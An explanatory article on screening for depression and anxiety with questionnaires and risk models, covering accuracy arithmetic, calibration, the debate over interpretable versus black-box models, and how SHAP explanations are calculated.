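# Explainable AI in screening for depression and anxiety: what clinicians and policymakers need to understand about risk models

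## How depression and anxiety are screened for, and what a risk model adds

Depression and anxiety disorders are among the most common mental illnesses, and many people who have them are never diagnosed. Health services screen for them by giving a short questionnaire to people not yet identified as ill, then assessing those who score high more fully. Researchers have also built risk models, which use statistics or machine learning to estimate a person's probability of depression or anxiety from facts about them. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to follow. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that try to show people what influenced an estimate. Clinicians may use these explanations in decisions about a patient, and health authorities may use them in deciding where money and services go. An explanation can mislead either group, so it matters which decisions call for a model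 that people can understand and which need other safeguards.

### The questionnaires

General practices use the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) more than any other screening instrument for depression. Its nine items match the nine symptoms that the DSM, the American diagnostic manual, uses to define a major depressive episode: low mood, loss of interest, disturbed sleep, tiredness, changed appetite, feelings of worthlessness, poor concentration, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Respondents rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. *Performance evaluation of a novel screening tool for depressive episodes in COMISA* lists the usual severity bands, which begin at 5 for mild symptoms, 10 for moderate, 15 for moderately severe and 20 for severe. Under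 the standard cut-off, a score of 10 or higher counts as a positive screen.

The GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) works the same way for anxiety. Its seven items cover feeling nervous, being unable to stop worrying, worrying about too many things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability, and a fear that something awful might happen. The total runs from 0 to 21, and the recommended cut-off is again 10. Clinics short of time can use only the first two items. This version is called the GAD-2 and has a cut-off of 3.

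The PHQ-4 is shorter still. It combines the GAD-2 with the two core items of the PHQ-9, low mood and loss of interest, as Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*. Each half is scored from 0 to 6 with a cut-off of 3, and a total of 6 or more out of 12 can indicate distress. Four questions fit easily into a telephone or internet survey, and researchers in the United States and Germany have used the PHQ-4 to monitor whole populations.

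A positive screen on any of these instruments is not a diagnosis, which requires a clinician to establish in an interview whether the person meets the full criteria for major depression or an anxiety disorder. Aktürk, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized anxiety disorder 7-item (GAD-7) and 2-item (GAD-2) scales*, a review for the Cochrane Library of medical evidence, state that the two anxiety scales alone can neither diagnose an anxiety disorder nor rule one out. The best cut-off also varies between studies. In Latvian primary care, *The reliability and diagnostic accuracy of the GAD-7 and GAD-2* found the best balance for generalised anxiety disorder at a GAD-7 score of 5, and in a sample of pregnant women *Diagnostic Validity of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder* found it at 7.

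### What a positive screen means

A questionnaire's sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder who screen positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who screen negative. To estimate how likely it is that a patient who screens positive has the disorder, a clinician needs both figures and the prevalence, which is the share of the screened group who have the disorder.

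Suppose a practice screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 (10%) have major depression, using a questionnaire with a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.85. The questionnaire will detect 88 of the 100 and miss 12. It will also flag 135 (15%) of the 900 patients without major depression. Of the 223 patients who screen positive, only 88, about 39%, have major depression.

The 0.88 sensitivity comes from a 2019 analysis of PHQ-9 studies. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) updated that analysis with individual data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. In studies that used a semi-structured interview, the kind closest to a clinical diagnosis, pooled sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off of 10 were both 0.85. With these figures, the practice finds 85 true cases instead of 88 and has the same 135 false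 positives, so about 39% of its positive results are still true cases. The revision makes little difference because sensitivity concerns only the 100 patients who are ill, while most of the positives come from the other 900.

Prevalence makes far more difference. Negeri and colleagues calculated that 23% of positives would have major depression where the prevalence is 5%, and 65% where it is 25%. The same score therefore means something different in a survey of the general public than in a hospital clinic. Specificity rose to 0.89 when they excluded people already diagnosed or in treatment, whom nobody would screen in practice. In the example, that would cut the false positives to 99 and raise the share of positives that are true to 46%.

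Raising the cut-off reduces false positives but increases missed cases. The table shows this for the same 1,000 patients, using the pooled figures from Negeri and colleagues.

| PHQ-9 cut-off | Cases found | Cases missed | False positives | Share of positives with depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98 | 2 | 423 | 19% |
| 8 | 92 | 8 | 234 | 28% |
| 10 | 85 | 15 | 135 | 39% |
| 12 | 75 | 25 | 90 | 45% |
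| 15 | 52 | 48 | 36 | 59% |

A cut-off of 10 gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, but Negeri and colleagues do not consider this a clinical reason to prefer it. The sensible choice depends on how much harm a missed case does, how much burden an unnecessary assessment imposes, and how many assessments the service can carry out.

The GAD-7, by contrast, misses many people who have an anxiety disorder. Aktürk and colleagues pooled 35 studies and put its sensitivity for generalised anxiety disorder at 0.64 and its specificity at 0.91. Among 1,000 people of whom 120 have the disorder, they expect 77 true positives, 79 false positives and 43 missed cases. For anxiety disorders of any kind, sensitivity falls to 0.48, so the scale misses about half of cases. These averages are rough, because the sensitivity that individual studies reported for generalised anxiety disorder ranged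 from 0.09 to 0.91.

These error rates may help explain why national bodies disagree about whether to screen for depression. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends it, while the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care and the UK National Screening Committee do not. There is little trial evidence to settle the matter. Negeri and colleagues knew of only one trial that had randomised people to screening or no screening and used the PHQ-9 or its eight-item version. It enrolled patients with recent heart disease and showed no benefit, but fewer than 40 people in each intervention group screened positive, too few to show reliably whether screening helps.

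### How a risk model works

A risk model can use information that a clinic already holds, so nobody has to fill in a form, and it produces a probability rather than the points total of a questionnaire. *Predictive modeling of depression and anxiety using electronic health records* (Nemesure, Heinz and colleagues, 2021) describes one example. The model's methods are now dated and its accuracy was modest, but any such model follows the same steps.

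The first step is to choose the inputs. Nemesure and colleagues used the records of 4,184 students who had a medical examination at a university in Nice. They had 59 facts about each student, including blood pressure, eyesight, housing, health insurance, smoking and meals. The researchers filled gaps with estimated values and combined some measurements, such as height and weight into body mass index. They deliberately left out all psychiatric information. Screening is meant to find people whose illness has gone unnoticed, but earlier models had relied on psychiatric billing codes and clinicians' notes, which exist mainly for patients already known to be ill.

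Some other models use answers to individual questionnaire items. Others use survey answers such as age, education and the hour of the response, as Cavus and colleagues did with a Brazilian sample. The editorial *AI with insight* summarises a review of 24 earlier reviews, which found that models could also use speech, facial expression and online behaviour. Wearable devices supply data on heart rate, sleep and movement.

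The second step is to define the label, the outcome that the model learns to predict. In Nice, students first answered questions about four typical symptoms of each disorder. Those who reported at least two symptoms of a disorder then had a full assessment by a medical provider against the DSM criteria. This process identified major depression in 12% of students and generalised anxiety disorder in 8%. Students who had a disorder but reported fewer than two of its four symptoms were not assessed further and were recorded as healthy, so their labels are wrong.

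The measured accuracy of a screening tool depends on how a true case is defined. Negeri and colleagues found that the PHQ-9, at the cut-off of 10, had a sensitivity of 0.85 against semi-structured interviews but only 0.64 against fully structured ones, which lay interviewers read out without using clinical judgement. Developers also change the definition of a true case when they change a risk model's label. A model whose label is a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more predicts who will score 10 or more, and by the arithmetic above, many of those people do not have major depression.

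The next step is training, in which a learning algorithm goes through labelled cases and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the labels. Nemesure and colleagues trained on 70% of the students and kept the other 30% for testing, because a model can fit the cases it has seen and still fail on new ones. They ran six different algorithms, including a neural network, and then trained another model to combine the six sets of predictions into one probability for each student, a calculation with too many layers for any clinician to trace by hand.

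To use a risk model for screening, somebody has to choose a cut-off probability and decide what happens to the people above it. At the cut-off that Nemesure and colleagues reported for depression, sensitivity was 55% and specificity 70%. Out of 1,000 students like those in the study, 120 would have depression. The model would flag 66 of them and miss 54, and it would also flag 264 students without depression. A flagged student would thus have a 20% chance of having depression, against 12% for a student picked at random. Among unflagged students, 92% would be free of depression, compared with 88% of all students. For anxiety, 16% of the flagged students had the disorder. With results like these, the only defensible response to a flag is a mild one, such as the further, non-invasive screening step the researchers had in mind.

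They also calculated SHAP values, a common measure of how much each input moved a prediction. Satisfaction with living conditions ranked highest for depression, and up-to-date vaccinations for anxiety. It is not obvious how a clinician should interpret the vaccination finding.

### Ranking people and getting the probabilities right

Developers usually sum up a model's accuracy in one number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with the condition above a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Nice model had an AUC of 0.67 for depression and 0.73 for anxiety, so it ranks a student with depression above one without it about two times in three. Its AUCs were on average 0.08 higher than those of logistic regression, an older and simpler method. The PHQ-9 has an AUC of 0.90 for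 depression when checked against semi-structured interviews. The comparison is a little unfair because the PHQ-9 asks about the symptoms that define depression, but it gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost without those questions.

Some published figures are much higher. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression*, pooled 16 studies with 1,189 patients and found an AUC of 0.96, a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.93. These figures should be read with caution. The review set out to include people with a clinical diagnosis of depression and healthy controls, and telling those groups apart is easier than finding undiagnosed cases in a waiting room full of people who are tired, in pain or worried. The studies also used different labels, from PHQ-9 scores to DSM criteria, and the choice affected the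 measured accuracy. Specificity dropped to 0.65 for the harder task of predicting a depressive episode, for which there were only three datasets.

AUC is also limited because it depends only on how a model ranks people. Suppose a model gives three groups of patients probabilities of depression of 5%, 10% and 20%, and these match the actual rates in each group. A second model gives the same groups 10%, 20% and 40%. Both models have the same AUC because they rank the patients identically, but the second estimates twice the actual risk for every group. A clinic that offers an interview to everyone at 20% or above would see only the top group if it used the first model, but the top two groups if it used the second.

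The second model lacks calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. Among people to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the condition. A model can also lose calibration when it is used in a new place. For example, one trained where 12% of people had depression will tend to overstate the risk in a clinic where 5% do, even if it still ranks patients well. This is why Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, want a model to be calibrated, to discriminate well between people with and without the outcome, and to perform well on data from outside its development. Nemesure and colleagues trained their model on students from one university and tested it on others from the same university, so the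 test could not show how it would perform elsewhere.

### One patient or a whole population

A clinician uses a risk model to help decide whether to go on to a full interview or a referral for one patient. If the decision is wrong, that patient either goes through an unnecessary assessment or misses out on treatment. The clinician can, however, check the model's explanation with the patient. If the model attributes a high risk to poor housing, the clinician can ask about the housing, and the patient may say that it is fine and that the trouble is at work.

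A health authority uses the same kinds of data to decide how many therapists a region needs or which groups a campaign should reach. It works with totals and averages and usually cannot interview individuals. Small errors in each person's probability may cancel out over a large population, but a systematic error will not, so calibration matters to the authority at least as much as ranking does. If a model puts the average risk at 12% in a town of 50,000 adults when the true rate is 8%, the authority will plan for 6,000 cases instead of 4,000.

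Questionnaire scores tempt authorities into a related mistake, which is to read the share of people who screen positive as the share who are ill. In the practice with 1,000 patients, 220 screened positive on the updated figures, or 22%, although only 10% had major depression. An authority that knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards:

prevalence = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

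With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.85, this gives (0.22 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 10%. With the sensitivity of 0.64 and specificity of 0.88 that Negeri and colleagues found against fully structured interviews, the estimate is 19%. Changing only the type of reference interview therefore nearly doubles the estimated need for services. Negeri and colleagues point to evidence that fully structured interviews produce many false diagnoses, which is a reason to trust the lower figure. The meta-analysis *Heterogeneidad en las estimaciones de prevalencia de síntomas depresivos con PHQ-8/PHQ-9* (2026) also advises against treating the share of people who score 10 or more as a universal measure of how common depression is.

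The clinician wants an explanation of why the estimate is high for a particular patient, while the authority wants to know which circumstances are associated with high risk across the population. An explanation that answers one question may not answer the other.

### What "explainable" means

Researchers in this field have not agreed on a definition of explainability. Joyce and colleagues searched for papers on explainable AI in mental health from 2018 to April 2022 and found 15 original studies and 10 reviews. Most of the brain-imaging studies did not define the term and only cited the technique they had used, implying that using it was enough to make a model explainable. Studies of survey data more often tried to define the term and consider how people might understand the results.

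Their own proposal is to replace explainability with understandability, which has two parts. They picture a model as two stages: the first turns the raw inputs *x* into features *f(x)*, and the second turns the features into an output, *g(f(x))*. Transparency concerns the first stage. A model is transparent if its inputs and features correspond closely to how people already understand them, or if the relationships between them make clinical sense. Body mass index would pass, since every doctor knows what it is and how to calculate it. Interpretability concerns the second stage, and a model has it if at least one of three conditions holds:

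- someone can state how the calculation turns features into the output;
- the model's parameters have a clinical meaning;
- the presentation lets a user explore how the output changes with the inputs.

A model that is both transparent and interpretable counts as understandable.

Joyce and colleagues give logistic regression as an example of a model that meets every condition. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to a sum *s*, and converts the sum into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A made-up model might start from −3, add 1.1 for poor sleep and add 0.7 for unemployment. Someone with neither problem has a sum of −3 and a probability of about 5%. Someone with both has a sum of −1.2 and a probability of about 23%. A clinician could check these results with a pocket calculator. Each weight also corresponds to an odds ratio. For poor sleep, the weight of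 1.1 gives an odds ratio of 3, which means that poor sleep triples the odds of depression in this model.

The third condition is much weaker than the other two. A neural network with a good interactive display could meet it, even though nobody can follow what happens inside the network. Joyce and colleagues expect that many applications will have to rely on this condition. Other authors define explainability even more loosely. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Methods and Omics for Mental Illness Diagnosis* describes explainable AI as a set of methods that make machine learning outputs interpretable, which means that interpretability can be added to any finished model.

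Two different products can therefore carry the same description. One is an interpretable model in the strict sense, meaning that a person can follow its whole calculation, as with the small regression above or a short points score like the PHQ-9 total. The other is a complex model with a post-hoc explanation, which is a separate calculation that describes how the model reached its output. A clinician using the second product sees this explanation instead of the model's own calculation, and the explanation can be wrong even when the estimate is right.

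## Whether a screening model must be simple enough to read

Researchers disagree about whether it is safer to screen with an interpretable model or a complex one with a post-hoc explanation. Much of the disagreement depends on how much accuracy a service loses by insisting on a model that its staff can follow.

### The dispute

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticizes the use of "black boxes", models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that a company keeps secret. She argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which.

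An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions well but misdescribe how the model calculates them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in US data, so an analyst could imitate the predictions with a second model that uses race, then wrongly conclude that the first model uses it too. Similarly, if a screening model relies on sleep and pain, an explanation that cites unemployment might match its output fairly well and still lead the clinician to focus on the wrong problem.

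One reply is that useful explanations are often simplified. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a comparison with the ideal gas law, which is not exactly true of any gas but still helps people understand gases. But physicists know when the gas law fails, whereas clinicians usually don't know when a post-hoc explanation does.

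Rudin also objects on practical grounds that clinicians often know things that are not in the database, and cannot sensibly adjust a risk estimate without knowing what went into it. Complex models also tend to need more data entry, which leads to more mistakes. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 entries that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. If 1% of entries are wrong, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. At the same error rate, about 45% of records for a model with 59 inputs, like the one from Nice, would contain an error, compared with about 9% of PHQ-9 forms.

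Her most important claim is that making a model interpretable often doesn't make it less accurate. When the data are meaningful facts in a table, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

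The opposing view is that a service should use whichever model performs best in tests, even if nobody can follow it. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without being sure why it stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials proved them wrong. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability but report that some authors have called the preference for it a "lethal prejudice".

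Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations but draw a different conclusion. They think current methods are unlikely to create trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous testing on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, and warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use. MIT News quotes their view that current techniques can broadly describe how a system works but are unreliable for individual decisions.

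Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer that explanation complements testing. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation can expose a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They also reject the comparison with drugs, arguing that the user of a complex tool has to recognise when it is failing, which is why health services let only specialists operate radiography machines. They think the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images. A single pixel means nothing on its own, but a clinician who learns that a prediction rested on body mass index and glucose can judge whether that makes sense.

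If an interpretable model is as accurate as a complex one in testing, most of this dispute is resolved, because accuracy is no longer a reason to choose the complex model.

### How interpretable models work

The most common interpretable model is logistic regression. Its main limitation is that each input's weight stays the same across the input's whole range. An extra hour of sleep, for example, has the same effect on the sum for someone who sleeps four hours as for someone who sleeps nine. The lasso is a version of regression that penalises large weights during training, which pushes the weights of weak inputs to zero and leaves a shorter list. A shorter list is easier to understand because, as Rudin notes, people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A clinician could check a regression with 30 inputs line by line but could not take it in all at once.

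A points score replaces the weights with small whole numbers. Here is an invented one for depression.

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Sleeps badly most nights | 2 |
| Has long-term pain | 1 |
| Is out of work | 1 |
| Exercises every week | −1 |

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of depression | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 35% | 55% |

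Suppose a woman sleeps badly, has back pain, has a job and swims every week. Her total is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 20%. If the practice interviews everyone with 2 points or more, she gets an interview. Her GP can see that bad sleep added 2 points. If she has just started working nights, the GP may decide to give those points less weight, and without them her probability would be 5%. The GP can also see that the score has no item for bereavement. If her husband died last month, her true risk may well be higher than 20%.

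Doctors have written points scores by hand for decades. Developers can also round the weights of a logistic regression, but Rudin says this tends to lose accuracy. She prefers algorithms that search for the best simple model directly. One way is to look for the model with the lowest value of:

share of people misclassified + λ × number of terms

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra term. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a term only if that term reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Screening needs a modified version of this formula, because the original gives missed cases and false positives equal weight. Where 10% of patients have depression, a model that flags nobody has an error rate of 10%, while the PHQ-9, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, has an error rate of 15%. The formula would therefore rank the model that flags nobody above the PHQ-9 unless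 the developer gave missed cases more weight.

A short decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. A rule list is similar but consists of a single sequence of "if" and "else if" statements. Rudin gives an example with three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS in one Florida county. Trees are easy to follow but coarse, because everyone who reaches the same endpoint gets the same probability. A tree with four endpoints can sort people into only four groups.

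An additive model gives each input its own curve instead of a single weight, so it can capture effects that don't follow a straight line. The curve for sleep, for example, might be high at four hours, lowest at seven or eight, and higher again at ten. To find a patient's risk, a clinician reads a value off each curve, adds the values and converts the sum into a probability, as in logistic regression. The model cannot show that two problems are worse together than their separate effects suggest unless the developer adds a term for that pair, and each such term makes the model harder to read.

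### What interpretability costs in accuracy

The student model from Nice had AUCs on average 0.08 higher than those of logistic regression, which seems to support using more complex models. However, its test group included only about 150 students with depression, so chance may explain part of the difference. Larger studies have found smaller differences.

*What machine learning teaches us about depression prediction across the life course* (Geurgas, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of model using a US survey that first interviewed 20,745 adolescents aged 12 to 18 and reached 15,701 of them again at ages 24 to 32. The inputs were roughly 100 facts about family, school, health and genes. The main label was a high score on the CES-D, another depression questionnaire, in either adolescence or adulthood. XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees, each trained to correct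 the errors of those before it, performed best. Its AUC was 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression, so it ranked two more pairs correctly in every 100. The genetic scores added nothing once the model had the other inputs. Because all the data came from one survey, the comparison cannot show how either model would perform elsewhere.

A British study gives stronger evidence because it tested an existing model on new patients. Nichols and colleagues used GP records from 2000 to 2012 to predict depression in people aged 15 to 24, comparing 98,562 cases with 281,248 people without depression. Their logistic regressions, one for each sex in each of two age groups, had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.72. Nickson, Singmann and colleagues repeated the work in *Replicability and reproducibility of predictive models for diagnosis of depression* (2023), using later records from the same database for 107,043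 cases and 214,086 comparison patients. They trained new logistic regressions and six alternatives, including XGBoost and a single decision tree.

Applied unchanged to the new patients, the original weights gave AUCs between 0.85 and 0.87, much higher than in the original study. The new patients came from later years but not from a different health system, though few screening models have been tested even to this extent.

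The closest comparison for anxiety comes from Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based identification of anxiety symptoms in Chinese community-dwelling older adults*. They studied 5,331 people aged 65 or over in Shenzhen, 605 of whom had a GAD-7 score of 5 or more. They trained six kinds of model on 70% of the sample and tested them on the rest. The table shows AUCs from this study and from the new models that Nickson and colleagues trained. The Shenzhen regression is a lasso.

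| Group | Single decision tree | Regression | Best complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, female, 15–18 | 0.838 | 0.886 | 0.891 |
| UK, female, 19–24 | 0.848 | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| UK, male, 15–18 | 0.863 | 0.882 | 0.889 |
| UK, male, 19–24 | 0.873 | 0.887 | 0.902 |
| Shenzhen, 65 and over | 0.744 | 0.893 | 0.900 |

Regression comes within 0.015 AUC of the best complex model in every group. The largest gap, for men aged 19 to 24, shrinks to 0.007 with the lasso instead of ordinary logistic regression. Nickson and colleagues cite a review of more than 70 studies that also found no significant advantage in AUC for machine learning over logistic regression. The single tree does worse in every group, and much worse in Shenzhen. The choice between regression and a tree can therefore affect performance more than the choice between regression and a complex model.

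Li and colleagues also produced a nomogram, a printed chart that lets a user work out a logistic regression by hand. Each input has a scale marked in points, and the user adds up the points and reads off a probability. The five inputs are a PHQ-9 score, scores for insomnia, loneliness and cognitive decline, and hours of sleep. The chart's AUC was 0.916, higher than that of any of the six models. This may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the inputs using the same test group on which they then measured accuracy. They have not tested the chart outside Shenzhen and say that clinical use would be premature.

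Regression probably did so well because the relationships in the data were simple. Li and colleagues found that estimated risk rose almost in a straight line with the PHQ-9 score. When effects are nearly linear and mostly add together, a complex model can improve little on regression.

A small difference in AUC can matter to patients. Suppose that a model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for people with and without depression. At a specificity of 0.85, raising the AUC from 0.88 to 0.90 would raise sensitivity from about 73% to 78%. In a practice of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have depression, the model would find about five more of them with no extra false positives. A service would have reason to want that gain if it held up in its own patients.

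### Uncertain labels and human review

It is hard to know whether such a gain is real, because a test measures how well the model agrees with the labels, and labels for depression and anxiety are often wrong. Nickson and colleagues counted people as cases if their records showed a depression diagnosis or an antidepressant prescription. They cite estimates that 25% to 35% of antidepressant prescriptions are outside the drug's licence, and doctors also use these drugs for chronic pain and other mental disorders. A complex model with an AUC 0.01 higher may be better at finding depression, or only at finding people who take antidepressants for something else.

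The Shenzhen nomogram uses four questionnaires with 30 items between them to predict the result of the seven-item GAD-7. A clinic could simply give people the GAD-7. Li and colleagues reply that the longer set shows whether insomnia or depression is behind a person's anxiety. But they measured everything at the same time, so their data cannot establish whether these conditions caused the anxiety or resulted from it.

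The British replication also shows why testing alone is not enough. The original model did very well by the standard that Ghassemi and colleagues recommend, since it became more accurate on new patients. When Nickson and colleagues looked for the reason, they found that GPs had recorded "low mood" for 6% of cases in the older data and 26% in the newer data, but for less than 1% of comparison patients in both. In the new regressions, a record of low mood raised the odds of depression more than 40-fold in some groups. The researchers suspect that GPs had begun to write "low mood" instead of making a first diagnosis of depression, partly because a formal diagnosis brought targets for follow-up assessments.

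If they are right, the model was partly finding patients whose depression a GP had already noticed, while screening is meant to find those whose depression has gone unnoticed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because removing low mood and five related inputs lowered the AUCs by only 0.04 to 0.07, leaving them well above the original figures. The number of GP visits also contributed. Cases had seen a GP about five times in the previous year, compared with 1.5 times for non-cases. Frequent visits can indicate any illness, and they give a doctor more chances to diagnose depression.

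A post-hoc explanation of a complex model might also have pointed to low mood. The regression's advantage is that its weights are the actual calculation, so they are certain to be a faithful explanation of it. But they don't necessarily reflect stable facts about depression. For women aged 19 to 24, an eating disorder multiplied the odds of depression by 2.3 in the original study and by 8.9 in the replication.

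The weights also do not show causes. Two points for bad sleep means only that bad sleep and depression tend to occur together, but a GP may assume that treating the insomnia will lower the patient's risk by that amount. An interpretable model may encourage this mistake more than an opaque one because its contents look like medical knowledge.

A positive screen normally leads to an interview, so a clinician has a chance to catch a false positive before treatment starts. This makes Rudin's argument somewhat weaker for screening than for her main examples, decisions such as bail and parole, where an error can keep someone in prison. But the interview helps only if clinicians notice when a model or its explanation is wrong, which they do not always do.

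Clinician review is much less useful for catching missed cases. If a model scans records automatically and flags nobody, no clinician will look at the patients it passed over. The argument for accuracy is strongest here, because no later step makes up for poor sensitivity. An interpretable model that runs unseen in the background offers almost no protection against missed cases, whereas a points score that a GP fills in during an appointment offers some, since the GP can still interview a patient who worries them despite a low total.

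Rudin suggests two rules for policymakers. The stronger one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. In screening, people would keep arguing about what "equally accurate" means, because the accuracy gaps are only 0.01 or 0.02 and the labels are doubtful. Her weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This suits screening better, because a health service could see how much accuracy the extra complexity adds and decide whether it is worth it. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) take a similar position in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*. They accept post-hoc explanations that have passed tests of stability and clinical validity, but want interpretable models to remain a benchmark where accuracy is comparable.

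### Speech, text and sensor data

All of these comparisons used facts already recorded in tables, such as a diagnosis, a questionnaire score or the number of GP visits. A voice recording, by contrast, contains thousands of air-pressure measurements per second, none of which means anything alone. The same is true of raw readings from a wristband, and the meaning of a word in a message often depends on the words around it. A logistic regression applied directly to such data would have few informative inputs. Complex models are useful here because they can find patterns in the data, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains for images. She adds that developers can build some interpretability into those models, and that she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box.

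Developers can also work in two stages, first turning the recording into a few meaningful measurements and then putting those into a simple model. Mekulu and colleagues did this for depression with a four-feature model trained on short stretches of conversation. *AI with insight* describes the model's ability to separate people with and without depression as moderate and its sensitivity as high. Such a model is likely to produce many false positives, which may be acceptable for a cheap first check in a clinic with few staff if the clinic can interview everyone who screens positive.

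The two-stage approach makes the final calculation easy to follow, but the measurements may still be opaque. Speaking rate is easy to understand and to check with a stopwatch. If a large language model rates how hopeless someone's words are, a clinician can see how many points the rating added but not how the language model produced it. In Joyce and colleagues' terms, the second stage of such a model is interpretable, but the first is not transparent. The clinician would still have to rely on tests of the rating's accuracy.

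## How explanations are calculated for complex models

Research on depression and anxiety commonly uses three methods of post-hoc explanation. SHAP and LIME explain the estimate for one person, while partial dependence profiles describe how a model behaves across a whole sample. In their general form, all three alter the inputs, run the model again and record how the estimate changes, so developers can apply them to almost any model.

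### SHAP: dividing up one person's estimate

A SHAP value is the amount by which one fact about a person raised or lowered their estimate, compared with the average estimate for a comparison group. It is hard to calculate because the effect of one fact can depend on the others.

A hypothetical model has two inputs, insomnia and financial strain. It estimates a risk of 0.20 for people with neither problem, 0.35 for people with insomnia alone, 0.30 for people with strain alone and 0.55 for people with both. If the comparison group is people with neither problem, the estimate for a patient with both is 0.35 above the baseline of 0.20. Insomnia alone adds 0.15 and strain alone adds 0.10, for a total of 0.25. The remaining 0.10 appears only when the problems occur together, so SHAP needs a rule for dividing it between the two.

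The Shapley value is a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a risk model, the calculation adds the facts about a person one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each fact changes the risk score.

| Order | Insomnia adds | Strain adds |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia first | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20 |
| Strain first | 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
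| Average | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Insomnia receives 0.20 and strain 0.15, which sum to the rise of 0.35. Each gets its own effect plus half of the shared 0.10.

For any number of inputs *M*, the formula for input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here *S* is a set of inputs that does not include *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and the sum runs over all such sets. The term v(S) is the model's average estimate when only the patient's values for the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, this share is always one half, so the table uses a simple average.

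Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the mathematical case for this rule. They considered every method that explains an estimate as a baseline plus one number per input, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties:

- the baseline and the attributions add up exactly to the model's estimate;
- an input that is missing gets an attribution of zero;
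- if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

The proof shows how to divide the credit once there is a rule for calculating v(S), the model's estimate when only the facts in S are known. The proof does not supply that rule, and different rules produce different SHAP values.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because each extra input doubles the number of sets. The student model from Nice had 59 inputs, which makes about 580 quadrillion sets. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of sets or uses a shortcut designed for one type of model.

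Users also need to know which scale SHAP values are on. Many programs calculate them on the sum that a model produces before converting it into a probability. On this log-odds scale, insomnia would receive 0.91 in the example and strain 0.68. A clinician who read these values as probabilities would badly misinterpret them.

To describe a whole sample, researchers usually calculate SHAP values for everyone in it, drop the minus signs, average the results for each input and rank the inputs by these averages. The ranking shows how much each input moves the model's estimates, but not in which direction, so an input that raises estimated risk for some people and lowers it for others can still rank first.

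### Why an attribution is not a cause

Like the weights in a points score, these numbers describe the model and not the causes of the patient's distress. For example, the patient's financial strain may be the result of losing their job because of depression.

If the strain went away, the model's estimate would drop from 0.55 to 0.35. That is a fall of 0.20, not the 0.15 attributed to strain, because the 0.10 shared by the two problems disappears when either one does. Dassen, in *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, also warns that a change in the prediction shown by a partial dependence profile does not generally mean that changing the input would change the real outcome.

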